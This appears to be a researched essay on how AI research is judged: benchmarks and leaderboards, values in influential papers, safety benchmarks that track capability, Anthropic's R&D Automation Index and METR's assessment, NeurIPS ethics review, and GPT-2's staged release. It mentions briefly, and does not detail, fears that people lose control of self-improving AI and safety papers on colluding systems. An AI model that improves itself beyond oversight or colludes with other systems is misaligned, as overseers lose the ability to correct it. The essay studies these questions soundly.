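2. They hold back some of the data. Systems learn from 60,000 pictures and take the test on 10,000 others, so that none can win by memorising the answers.
3. They define a score, in this case accuracy, the share of test pictures that a system names correctly.
4. Researchers report their scores, and a leaderboard forms. They call the best result so far the state of the art.
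5. Papers and careers follow the leaderboard. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, found that a state-of-the-art score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for getting a paper into the major machine learning conferences.

By the fifth step, few people still think about the choices made in the first and third. An invented example shows why those choices matter. A hospital wants software to sort referral letters into urgent and routine, and a benchmark tests two systems on 1,000 letters, 100 of them urgent.

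| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters marked routine | 40 | 5 |
| Routine letters marked urgent | 10 | 55 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 94.0% |

System A tops the leaderboard because accuracy treats all errors as equally bad, but it would leave eight times as many urgent patients waiting as System B. If missing an urgent case is *w* times as bad as a false alarm, the harm is 40*w* + 10 for A and 5*w* + 55 for B, so B is better whenever *w* is above 45/35, or about 1.3. Most doctors would surely set *w* much higher. The designers could fix this by changing the metric, but no metric calculated from the letters would show whether the patients had agreed to the letters being used to train software.

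### How a military funder changed the field

The sociologists Koch and Peterson traced the history of benchmarking through 45 interviews, archives, and data on 90,000 papers. For AI's first three decades, its main American funder was DARPA, the research agency of the Department of Defense, which gave large grants to a few universities and asked for little in return. Leading researchers disagreed about what intelligence was. John McCarthy thought it consisted of logical reasoning, while Marvin Minsky thought it emerged from many simple modules working together, and no experiment could decide between them. DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, they relied on signs such as "body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when researchers presented it. The funding ended in the late 1980s, after years of inflated promises.

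In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Each team would build a program to transcribe recordings that were new to it. The program that got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, between a program from Carnegie Mellon that followed hand-written rules and a statistical one from the company BBN Technologies. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but BBN's program won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams were invited. One researcher complained that the contests were like being back in first grade, but by then little other funding was available.

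Benchmarks let researchers compare rival methods, newcomers see what they had to beat, and funders see what they were getting. They also gave unpopular ideas a chance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, once carried a stigma. He thinks it took striking results on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, to change people's minds. A neural network called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. Its design was nearly the same as that of a network from 1989. The main difference was size. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable parameters, which its makers trained using graphics cards, while the older network had about 10,000.

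The field then became what Koch and Peterson call an "epistemic monoculture", a research community with a handful of dominant organisations, one line of research and a single measure of good work. They compare it to growing one crop, which can be very productive but leaves no variety. Bigger networks with more data scored better, and only the largest technology companies could afford them. For everyone else, the safest way to publish was to slightly improve the best-scoring model. The leaderboards did not measure the drawbacks, which include electricity use, scraped personal data and biases too widespread to remove. They also did not reflect workers' pay. ImageNet itself depended on online workers whom researchers could pay less than the minimum wage, and some researchers have since expressed regret about this.

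The evidence for a monoculture is good up to 2018, when the data on papers end, but it does not show that benchmarks caused it. Deep learning may have crowded out its rivals because it worked better. Researchers also kept publishing on the rival methods at a roughly steady rate while deep learning papers multiplied, so the rivals lost share but not all of researchers' interest. Wilson's story counts against the claim that benchmarking is inherently conservative, because a benchmark allowed an unfashionable method to win.

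### Whether benchmarks removed the dispute about goals

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking let AI researchers make progress without first agreeing on what intelligence is. The speech contests support this claim, since in two years they did more to settle whether to use rules or statistics than decades of debate had done. But that argument was about methods. DARPA had already chosen the goal, which was to transcribe speech for military and commercial use, and the teams accepted it when they entered. The dispute about goals had moved, unresolved, from the researchers to their funder, as Koch and Peterson recognise when they write that the field ceded its autonomy.

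There is also a less political explanation for the spread of benchmarks. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) draws on interviews with researchers who work on language. Senior academics remembered a community so small that everybody knew everybody, and they dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the field was growing fast. Some thought newcomers had brought the practice from machine learning and statistics. Others thought researchers needed a new way to track progress once they could no longer do so through friends. This history is compatible with the political one, since DARPA could have started a practice that later spread because the field had grown too large to rely on personal contact. But if researchers adopted benchmarks to replace personal contact, the loss of debate about goals was a side effect.

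A field can use benchmarks and still judge work by other standards. The first editor of the field's first journal asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as test results. Papers of the time often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which methods learned from less data. By Koch and Peterson's own account, accuracy became the sole measure only after 2012, when scores rose reliably with size and companies could pay for it.

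This history does not fit the strong form of the insulation claim very well. The standard that researchers now treat as their own came from an outside funder that wanted to influence their work. Outsiders can therefore change what the field counts as success, at least if they control the grants. People with moral objections rarely have. Researchers showed in 2017 that language models associated women with nursing and men with medicine. Six years later, image generators asked for pictures of criminals still produced almost exclusively brown men. Critics had publicly presented good evidence of the problem, but they had no reward to offer for fixing it.

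### What influential papers give as their reasons

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough study of what machine learning researchers say they value. It covers the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers from several disciplines read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and marked every sentence that presented some quality of the work as desirable. They started with a list of ethical principles and user rights, to avoid overlooking them, and added other values as they found them. They also graded how far each paper connected its project to a need in society and discussed possible harm.

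| What the papers contained | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance as a value | 96% |
| Generalisation to new data | 89% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| No mention of any societal need or impact | 68% |
| Some explanation of how the project meets a societal need | 15% |
| A rigorous explanation of this | 4% |
| A discussion of possible negative effects | 1% |

One further paper mentioned that negative effects were possible, and the other 98 did not. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. These figures come from the final published version. Some sources still use figures from an earlier draft. For example, *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) gives 87% for performance, and VentureBeat's *Study finds that few major AI research papers consider negative impacts* gives 71% for no mention of societal need. The differences don't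 affect the conclusion.

Pairs of readers independently coded 40% of the papers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.79 on whether a paper discussed negative effects and 0.60 on its societal justification, but only 0.45 on which values it contained. The finding that almost no papers discuss harm is therefore the most reliable result as well as the most striking. Birhane and colleagues also argue that the field defines values such as efficiency in ways that concentrate power in companies and elite universities. This claim depends much more on interpretation, but its critics would still have to explain why the share of papers with company ties nearly doubled to 79% over the decade.

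Researchers may have considered harms that their papers don't mention. Conference papers are short, and researchers fill them with what they expect reviewers to reward, so the study is better evidence of the field's standards than of what researchers privately thought about harm. In both 2008 and 2018, a paper could become one of the most cited of its year without mentioning who it might harm. The percentages apply only to influential papers because the sample was not random, and the sample ends before NeurIPS began asking for impact statements in 2020.

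*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) uses automatic labelling to track the values expressed in abstracts over time and across subfields. This method can cover far more papers than hand-coding, but abstracts are unlikely to discuss harm at length. Birhane and colleagues had earlier tested automatic labelling on their own sample and found that it favoured values that were easy to spot and missed subtler ones. Their hand-coded figures for harm therefore remain the better guide, though they are now old.

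### The values inside a score

Benchmarks reflect moral values. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) use the history of IQ tests to argue that no benchmark could be free of them. Intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. To call people intelligent is to report what they can do and also to praise them, so anyone who decides which abilities belong in the test is deciding which abilities deserve praise.

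Some psychologists hope to avoid this with statistics. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a hidden factor, *g*, to explain why people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. If intelligence is just *g*, it seems to be purely a matter of measurement. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level of ability and leaves open how to divide and define narrower abilities, such as working memory. Researchers must also explain why a score matters, usually by showing that it predicts success at something important, so they have to decide what is important. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties. British schools later used such tests to sort children into longer academic courses and shorter, less academic ones, and both uses influenced what counted as a good test.

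Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li find the same three ways that values enter machine learning: the choice of tasks, the choice of what makes a test valid, and path dependence, in which a benchmark and the methods that do well on it reinforce each other. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example of path dependence. As deep learning rose, researchers increasingly tested systems in settings with plentiful data and computing power, where deep learning does best. This favoured organisations with plenty of both.

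The argument is convincing against anyone who thinks accuracy is neutral. In the hospital example, ranking the systems by accuracy meant setting *w* to 1, which is a bad moral judgement. But the insulation claim is about whether moral considerations reach the people who decide, and a benchmark can contain a moral judgement that nobody considered. The designers may have chosen accuracy because everyone else did. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li want designers to consider these values and write them down, which would at least give critics something specific to object to. Critics would still need enough influence to get the metric changed, and by then hundreds of papers may have used the old one.

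### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

AI research rewards benchmark scores, so safety researchers have built many benchmarks for safety, covering honesty, resistance to misuse and much else. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether these benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. It compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated the correlation between the two. A correlation near 1 means that the most capable models also score highest on the safety benchmark, while one near 0 means that a model's capability is almost no help in predicting its safety score.

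Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability and with the computing power used in training. One was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A developer can raise its safety score on such a test by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, however, more capable models came out as more dangerous. The paper recommends that safety researchers concentrate on goals that they can empirically separate from general capability.

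A gain in safety can be real even when it correlates with capability. If a larger model gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses, its users are safer, whatever the developer intended. The correlation also describes only existing models, and a safety property might rise with capability only because nobody has yet worked on it directly. Requiring safety research to be separable from capability research could steer people away from useful problems. These are good reasons not to discard a benchmark merely because it tracks capability. But a better score on such a benchmark doesn't show that a safety concern changed any of the developer's decisions, because pursuing capability alone would have produced the same result.

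### When the public tests run out

Criticism of benchmarks has not stopped. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should judge work by its ideas, points out that the winner often depends on which test set someone happened to choose, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the improvement a paper reports. A more pressing problem for frontier developers is that their models now score close to the maximum, so benchmarks no longer separate good models from better ones. Researchers call such benchmarks saturated. CORE-Bench, for example, asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models scored about 20% in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later.

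Anthropic adds that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, because this happens inside companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that existing benchmarks are insufficient for this. It warns that the public depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release.

That information is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Code is only part of research, so this does not mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if a line of code was still worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and he disclosed that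 only Claude had checked his mathematics. An earlier attempt by Anthropic used a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company had framed the questions.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more systematic measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also gives figures on how the company monitors its AI agents and divides its computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reviews internal work records, including Slack messages, and rates the work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved.

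AL3 and AL4 are the levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task while a person directs it closely. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. An engineer who has Claude write one function at a time and corrects each one is working at AL3. If she asks it to find out why a training run is slow and it returns with a tested fix, that is AL4. To reach AL5, Claude would have to notice the problem itself, decide what to do, and deploy the fix.

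In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI is risky. A more basic problem is that the index measures how people divide up work, not how fast the research moves. Handing over a few crucial tasks could speed up research much more than handing over many routine ones.

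A rise in the index can please some people and alarm others. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that several companies, including Anthropic, are working towards AI that improves itself with little or no human help. Some see this as the future of AI development, while others fear that people will lose control of it. Anthropic presents the index as a way for the public to keep watch, but an investor could take the 26% figure as a sign that the company is ahead.

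Rewarding managers for raising the index and having a regulator limit it would distort it in opposite directions. Managers who earned bonuses for raising it could supervise Claude less closely, which would move work from AL3 to AL4 without any improvement in the model. Under a regulatory limit, the company could have an engineer nominally direct every step, and the same work would return to AL3. At least 64% of the work is now at AL3, just below the threshold for AL4, so a small change in how raters understand "closely" could change the index substantially.

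The index can still serve as a warning if someone other than the company calculates it and the company must act when the index reaches a certain level, which is how capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks are meant to work. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new advanced model to build successors addresses the same danger, but it applies to every such model regardless of the index. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor the figures, and METR has already examined how far AI is accelerating research there.

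METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the two uses. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is both a commercial reason and a respectable safety reason, since publishing the evidence might speed up the process the assessment was meant to warn about. Even with a high level of access, METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it showed overall.

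## Ethics review of machine learning papers

A high benchmark score helps a paper get into a conference, but reviewers could still reject it because of the harm it might do. Until 2020, the leading machine learning conferences hardly asked reviewers to consider such harm. Ethics boards usually had not reviewed the research before it began either, as they would have in medicine or psychology.

### Research without human subjects

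In the United States, an institutional review board, a committee usually based at a university or hospital, must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. The boards follow a federal regulation called the Common Rule. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board can reject a study or halt one that has caused unexpected serious harm to its subjects. University officials cannot approve a study the board has rejected.

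Most AI research falls outside the Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, because it has no human subjects as the rule defines them. A human subject is a living person with whom researchers interact, or whose identifiable private information they use. Private information means details that the person could reasonably expect nobody to record or publish, such as a medical record. Text and photographs that people have posted publicly seldom count as private, so a team can usually collect millions of them without asking an ethics board. The rule also applies only to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, which generally leaves out a company training a model with its own money.

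When a board does review an AI project, it has to ignore most of what critics of AI worry about. Boards weigh a study's risks against its benefits, but they should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. Suppose a university team photographs 50 volunteers to build a face recognition system. The board would check that the volunteers had consented and that the team stored the pictures securely. It would not consider whether the police might later use the system to identify demonstrators.

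The exclusion of long-range effects from board review dates from 1981 and has a reasonable justification. A board that could consider such effects might block a study of welfare payments because its members feared that politicians would use the findings to cut them. The doctors and local residents who serve on boards also have no special ability to predict these effects. In AI research, however, misuse and bias mostly come from applying what researchers have learned, so the exclusion puts most of these harms outside review. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by the HHS advisory committee SACHRP, proposes a modest extension under which boards would also try to reduce risks to living non-subjects whom the research may endanger. That would cover a pedestrian near a self-driving car being tested, but probably not someone who loses a job to a finished product years later.

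### The impact statement of 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. The organisers gave contradictory accounts of how ethics would affect acceptance. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the organisers warned in the call for papers that a submission might be rejected on ethical grounds, but promised in the conference FAQ that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement. About 9% of submissions left the statement out, and most of the others had one of about 100 words. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers in which respondents saw the statement as a burden and most had spent less than two hours on it.

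At NeurIPS 2020, technical reviewers could flag a paper over ethical concerns. A pool of 22 people with expertise in areas such as AI policy and fairness then assessed only the 13 flagged papers that had already received strong technical reviews. Reviewers rejected four papers on ethical grounds, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020), while the conference accepted about 1,900.

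### What authors wrote

Nanayakkara and colleagues took the accepted papers in random order and read statements until new ones stopped adding new themes, which happened after 300.

| Theme | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Generalisation to new data | 15% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Work and employment | 6% |
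| Media, including disinformation | 6% |

The most common theme in the statements was efficiency, a technical virtue that researchers already praised in their papers, and many authors did not explain whom it would benefit. Nearly two-thirds of the statements mentioned someone the work might affect, though often only by naming a field such as healthcare. Fewer than a quarter indicated who should address a risk. In 9% of statements, authors wrote that their work was too theoretical to have foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In another 10%, authors described possible consequences even though their work was theoretical, which makes the first group's reason less convincing.

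*Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examined the 91 papers on adversarial machine learning at the same conference. This field studies attacks that make AI systems fail and defences against them. Of the 88 papers with statements, 45 discussed negative effects. The most common concern, mentioned in 23 papers, was that someone would use a published attack. Only 13 named harms to society other than security problems, and 58 of the statements mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work.

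Albert and colleagues also found that 62 of the 88 statements treated resistance to attack as good in itself. A face recognition system that nobody can fool is good for its owner but bad for a dissident the owner is trying to find. The four researchers wanted their field to build more tools for such people, so they were looking for this blind spot. However, they read every paper at least twice, settled disagreements by discussion, and published the question they dropped because they could not answer it reliably.

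The requirement clearly changed what researchers wrote. In the study of 100 influential papers from 2008 to 2019, almost none discussed negative effects, whereas about half of the adversarial papers did so a year later, although the samples are too different for an exact comparison. There is much less evidence that the requirement changed what they researched. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors had written their statements near the end of a project, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the work was well advanced. Only five of the 88 adversarial papers discussed whether the research itself had been done ethically.

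### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS required the statement for one year. In March 2021, the conference's four programme chairs announced a checklist in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). NeurIPS (2021) described it as consolidating the previous year's effort, since one form now covered reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and social impact. According to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), the conference still encouraged discussion of negative effects but no longer required it.

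The checklist avoided some of the statement's problems. Theorists no longer had to write a paragraph saying they had nothing to discuss, and authors faced specific questions about matters such as personal data. But the checklist also made the general question about harm easier to avoid. Jessica Hullman (2024) recalls in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* that by 2023 the question began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", and authors could answer yes, no or not applicable. The 2020 statement did not count towards the page limit, but a discussion of harm in the main text now counts towards the nine-page limit and leaves less room for results.

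It is hard to know whether authors fill in the checklist honestly. At the 2024 conference, Goldberg and colleagues offered authors an AI assistant that compared their checklist answers with their papers. Authors submitted 234 papers, and more than 70% of those who answered a survey found the assistant useful. But the researchers showed that authors could raise their scores by inventing justifications, which suggests that automatic checking is more useful for helping careful authors than for catching careless ones.

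### Which papers reviewers flag

From 2021, ethics reviewers looked at every flagged paper, whether or not it was likely to be accepted, because the organisers wanted to educate authors. The number of flagged papers grew quickly, but rejections on ethical grounds stayed rare.

| Year | Papers in ethics review | Ethics reviewers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 | 22 | Four refused |
| 2021 | 265 | 105 | One refused, eight accepted after meeting conditions |
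| 2022 | 474 | 128 | Ethics chairs recommended refusing four dataset papers or accepting them on conditions |
| 2023 | 502 | 396 | No refusals reported |

The figures for 2021 come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) and cover the conference's main track, which received 9,122 submissions. A separate track for datasets rejected another paper partly on ethical grounds. Most ethics reviewers asked authors to discuss a problem in the paper. Some asked for new experiments, a different dataset or limits on sharing the code, so review changed some finished work.

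Technical reviewers rarely agreed on which papers to flag. As an experiment, the organisers sent 882 papers from 2021 to two committees. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That is a little better than chance, about 0.11 on the scale of agreement that Birhane and colleagues used. Some reviewers flagged papers just because they disliked them. Others missed papers on generating faces and voices, or papers that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons. The chairs found these only by searching for keywords late in the process.

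The ethics reviewers often disagreed as well. The percentages in Bengio and colleagues' account imply that when two of them read the same paper, both saw an ethical problem in about 39% of cases, neither did in 35%, and they split over the remaining 26%. Reviewers could therefore easily miss a troubling paper or make an author answer an unfounded complaint.

*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no apparent ethical issue. Other conferences have had similar trouble. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, for reviewers of language research, state that most flags arrive without any justification.

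NeurIPS (2023) reported that the share of papers flagged had fallen from 4.37% to 3.77% in a year, and its ethics chairs thought researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The main-track figures don't support this view very well. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without naming a concern, but in 2023 they had to name one. Of the 362 flags in 2022, 80 had no named concern. (Luccioni and colleagues gave an earlier, higher count of 419.) Without those 80, the rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. The rate for dataset papers did fall steeply, which could mean that authors had learned what reviewers would object to.

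### The procedure in 2026

The conference now has a code of ethics, and review under it works as follows:

1. Authors complete the checklist. They must consider negative effects on society but need not write a section about them.
2. Technical reviewers and the area chairs who supervise them read the paper, and may flag a possible breach of the code.
3. Ethics reviewers, who are volunteers with up to five papers each, comment on the risks and suggest ways to reduce them.
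4. The authors can reply, and the technical reviewers and area chair consider the comments when they judge the paper.
5. In extreme cases the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, regardless of its scientific quality.

Ethics reviewers cannot reject papers, as NeurIPS (2026) explains in its handbook. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the technical reviews as the "sole decision-making process" and says that ethics review is not meant as punishment. The handbook also advises reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harm. This is sensible, because authors who expect a penalty for honesty will tick "not applicable", but it also means that reviewers should not normally mark a paper down because its author admits a danger.

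The code covers ethics in more detail than safety. It requires fair pay for research participants, asks authors to seek consent from people in new datasets, and rules out using surveillance to predict race or sexuality. On safety, it asks authors to consider whether their technology could injure or kill people through direct use, side effects or misuse, and it bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. It does not mention people losing control of an AI system, though an ethics reviewer could treat that as a side effect.

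NeurIPS lets authors post a paper publicly before or during review, so anyone can read it and use its method even if the conference later rejects it. The authors lose a publication, which matters much more to a doctoral student than to a company with a product to sell.

### Review before the money arrives

In 2020, Stanford University began asking the same questions earlier, when researchers apply for grants. It runs an Ethics and Society Review with its institute for human-centred AI, which funds researchers at the university. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will address them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may send it back with questions or suggestions. Researchers do not receive the grant until they have completed the process.

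Bernstein and colleagues reported on the scheme's first year in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). The panel considered 41 proposals and most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve more kinds of people in the research, possible misuse, and whom the data represented. All 26 researchers who answered the question were willing to go through the review again, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project. With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. Bernstein and colleagues were evaluating a scheme they had helped to create and run, and they relied on what researchers said about their own projects, without comparing them with projects that had skipped the review.

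Even so, 58% is more encouraging than any figure from the conferences, and timing is a likely reason. At the proposal stage, a team can easily choose a different dataset or add a community group to the project. The only main-track paper that NeurIPS refused in 2021 was rejected because the chairs wanted changes too demanding to make before the publication deadline. The same changes might have been routine if someone had asked for them two years earlier.

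Late review also has advantages. Reviewers can judge an actual result, whereas a proposal may describe a project that changes completely within months. Late review can also deter researchers, who will probably avoid a withdrawn dataset if they expect a conference to reject papers that use it. But deterrence requires reviewers to flag problems consistently and chairs to sometimes reject papers, and in 2021 the main track rejected one paper out of more than 9,000 on ethical grounds.

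### GPT-2 and the attempt to withhold a result

In February 2019, the year before NeurIPS introduced its statement, OpenAI took a more drastic precaution when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a news report or a story in fairly convincing prose. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam or abuse. It called the decision an experiment and hoped to start a wider discussion about what AI researchers should publish.

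Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making it harder for others to reproduce the work. Some critics thought the company was exaggerating the danger for publicity, and others pointed out that academics could not study the model without access to it. One would expect this reaction from Merton's norm of open communication.

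OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. By then two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published a copy of similar size, which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a copy, but decided against it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. Nobody could have forced him to withhold it, so moral argument changed at least one researcher's decision.

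OpenAI said when it released the full model that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the danger had been imaginary, that the delay had helped, or that spammers had used the smaller versions without anyone noticing. The delay gave outside researchers time to study how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it.

Concern about GPT-2 changed how OpenAI released it, so this case contradicts the strong claim that capability research is insulated from ethical and safety deliberation. A weaker version of the claim still holds, because OpenAI raised its concern publicly only after it had built the model, and the debate was about how to release it. The decision also cost the company little, since it had no commercial language model to sell in 2019.

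That changed in 2020, when OpenAI kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and sold access to it. The company said this would make misuse easier to stop and help pay for its research. Withholding a model now served both safety and revenue, so it was no longer good evidence that safety was the deciding reason.

### Results that no conference reviews

The GPT-3 paper went through peer review and appeared at NeurIPS in December 2020, where it won one of the best paper awards. It included a discussion of misuse, bias and energy use. But OpenAI had posted the paper in May and offered the first customers access to GPT-3 in June, so the reviewers were assessing a model that was already in use.

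OpenAI published its own technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023. The company left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Frontier developers now usually announce their leading models in reports and system cards that they write themselves, and no outside reviewer can require another experiment or refuse publication. When a developer also keeps the training data secret, outsiders cannot check for many of the problems that ethics reviewers at NeurIPS look for, such as missing consent, breaches of privacy and copyright violations.

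Conferences may still influence companies indirectly, because many company researchers trained at universities and continue to publish. Luccioni and colleagues write that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up internal ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as a reason. If so, the conference helped bring ethical questions into organisations whose internal work it could not review. But as organisers, Luccioni and colleagues had an interest in believing this, and they gave no example of a project that an internal review had stopped or changed. A company can also use its own review to protect itself from criticism, as many researchers accused Google of doing in 2020 over a paper on the dangers of language models.

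One developer has since sought outside review for a leading model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on it that September. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added details about the training data and the model's safety. These details improved the public record, but they appeared almost eight months after DeepSeek made the model available to download.

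## Whether safety research and capability research are separate

Frontier developers can release a model without any conference's approval, so moral and safety concerns probably do not reach them mainly through peer review. Researchers might bring those concerns to work themselves. It is hard to describe capability research as insulated from safety if the people who study AI's dangers also build the systems, or share colleagues, methods and fears with those who do. It could still be insulated from ethics.

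### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between safety researchers and ethics researchers. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove papers that weren't really about either subject, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by dividing its safety keywords by its total from both lists, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. They called a paper pure safety if it scored 1, pure ethics if it scored 0, and mixed otherwise. About nine in ten papers were either pure safety or pure ethics.

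Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way and linked those who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of the links joined two people in the same field. The separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) imply that random pairing would have produced about half. But the fields may be less separate than this suggests, because 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network were mixed. The overall figure is exactly consistent with the two separate figures if the calculation has only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field.

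Roytburg and Miller also tested the effect of removing the best-connected authors. Without the top 400, the share of links within a field rose to 90.7%. Before any removals, 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics, and this share fell to zero after 100 removals. They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, 1% of authors still lay on 52.9% of the chains, and the share again fell to zero after 100 removals. Any co-authorship network of this shape would therefore depend heavily on a few people. The evidence that researchers tend to stay in their own field is much stronger.

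Researchers can share concerns without writing papers together. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of which they collected from laboratories and individual researchers. One of them read every title and abstract and labelled the risks. Researchers in both fields worried about models that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, undisclosed training data, misuse and weak governance. Data collection without consent and the management of workers by software appeared almost exclusively in ethics papers, while systems that improve themselves or collude with one another appeared almost exclusively in safety papers. The most common risks in the safety papers included poor modelling choices and overfitting, in which a system does well on familiar data and badly on anything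 else. Capability researchers would also want to fix these problems, even if their only aim were a working product.

Both studies compare safety with ethics, and neither measures how separate safety researchers are from capability researchers. Roytburg and Miller discarded every paper that wasn't about safety or ethics, so someone who wrote two safety papers and ten on making models faster would appear in their network as a pure safety researcher. A proper test would keep the other 96,000 or so papers, count how often safety authors write capability papers, and record who they write them with.

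### Safety on the field's own terms

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) comes closer to such a test because it includes papers on every subject. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers.

| | Safety (2,182 papers) | Ethics (4,226 papers) |
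|---|---|---|
| Appeared at machine learning or language conferences | 97.1% | 65.8% |
| Used automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Mentioned harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Studied people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
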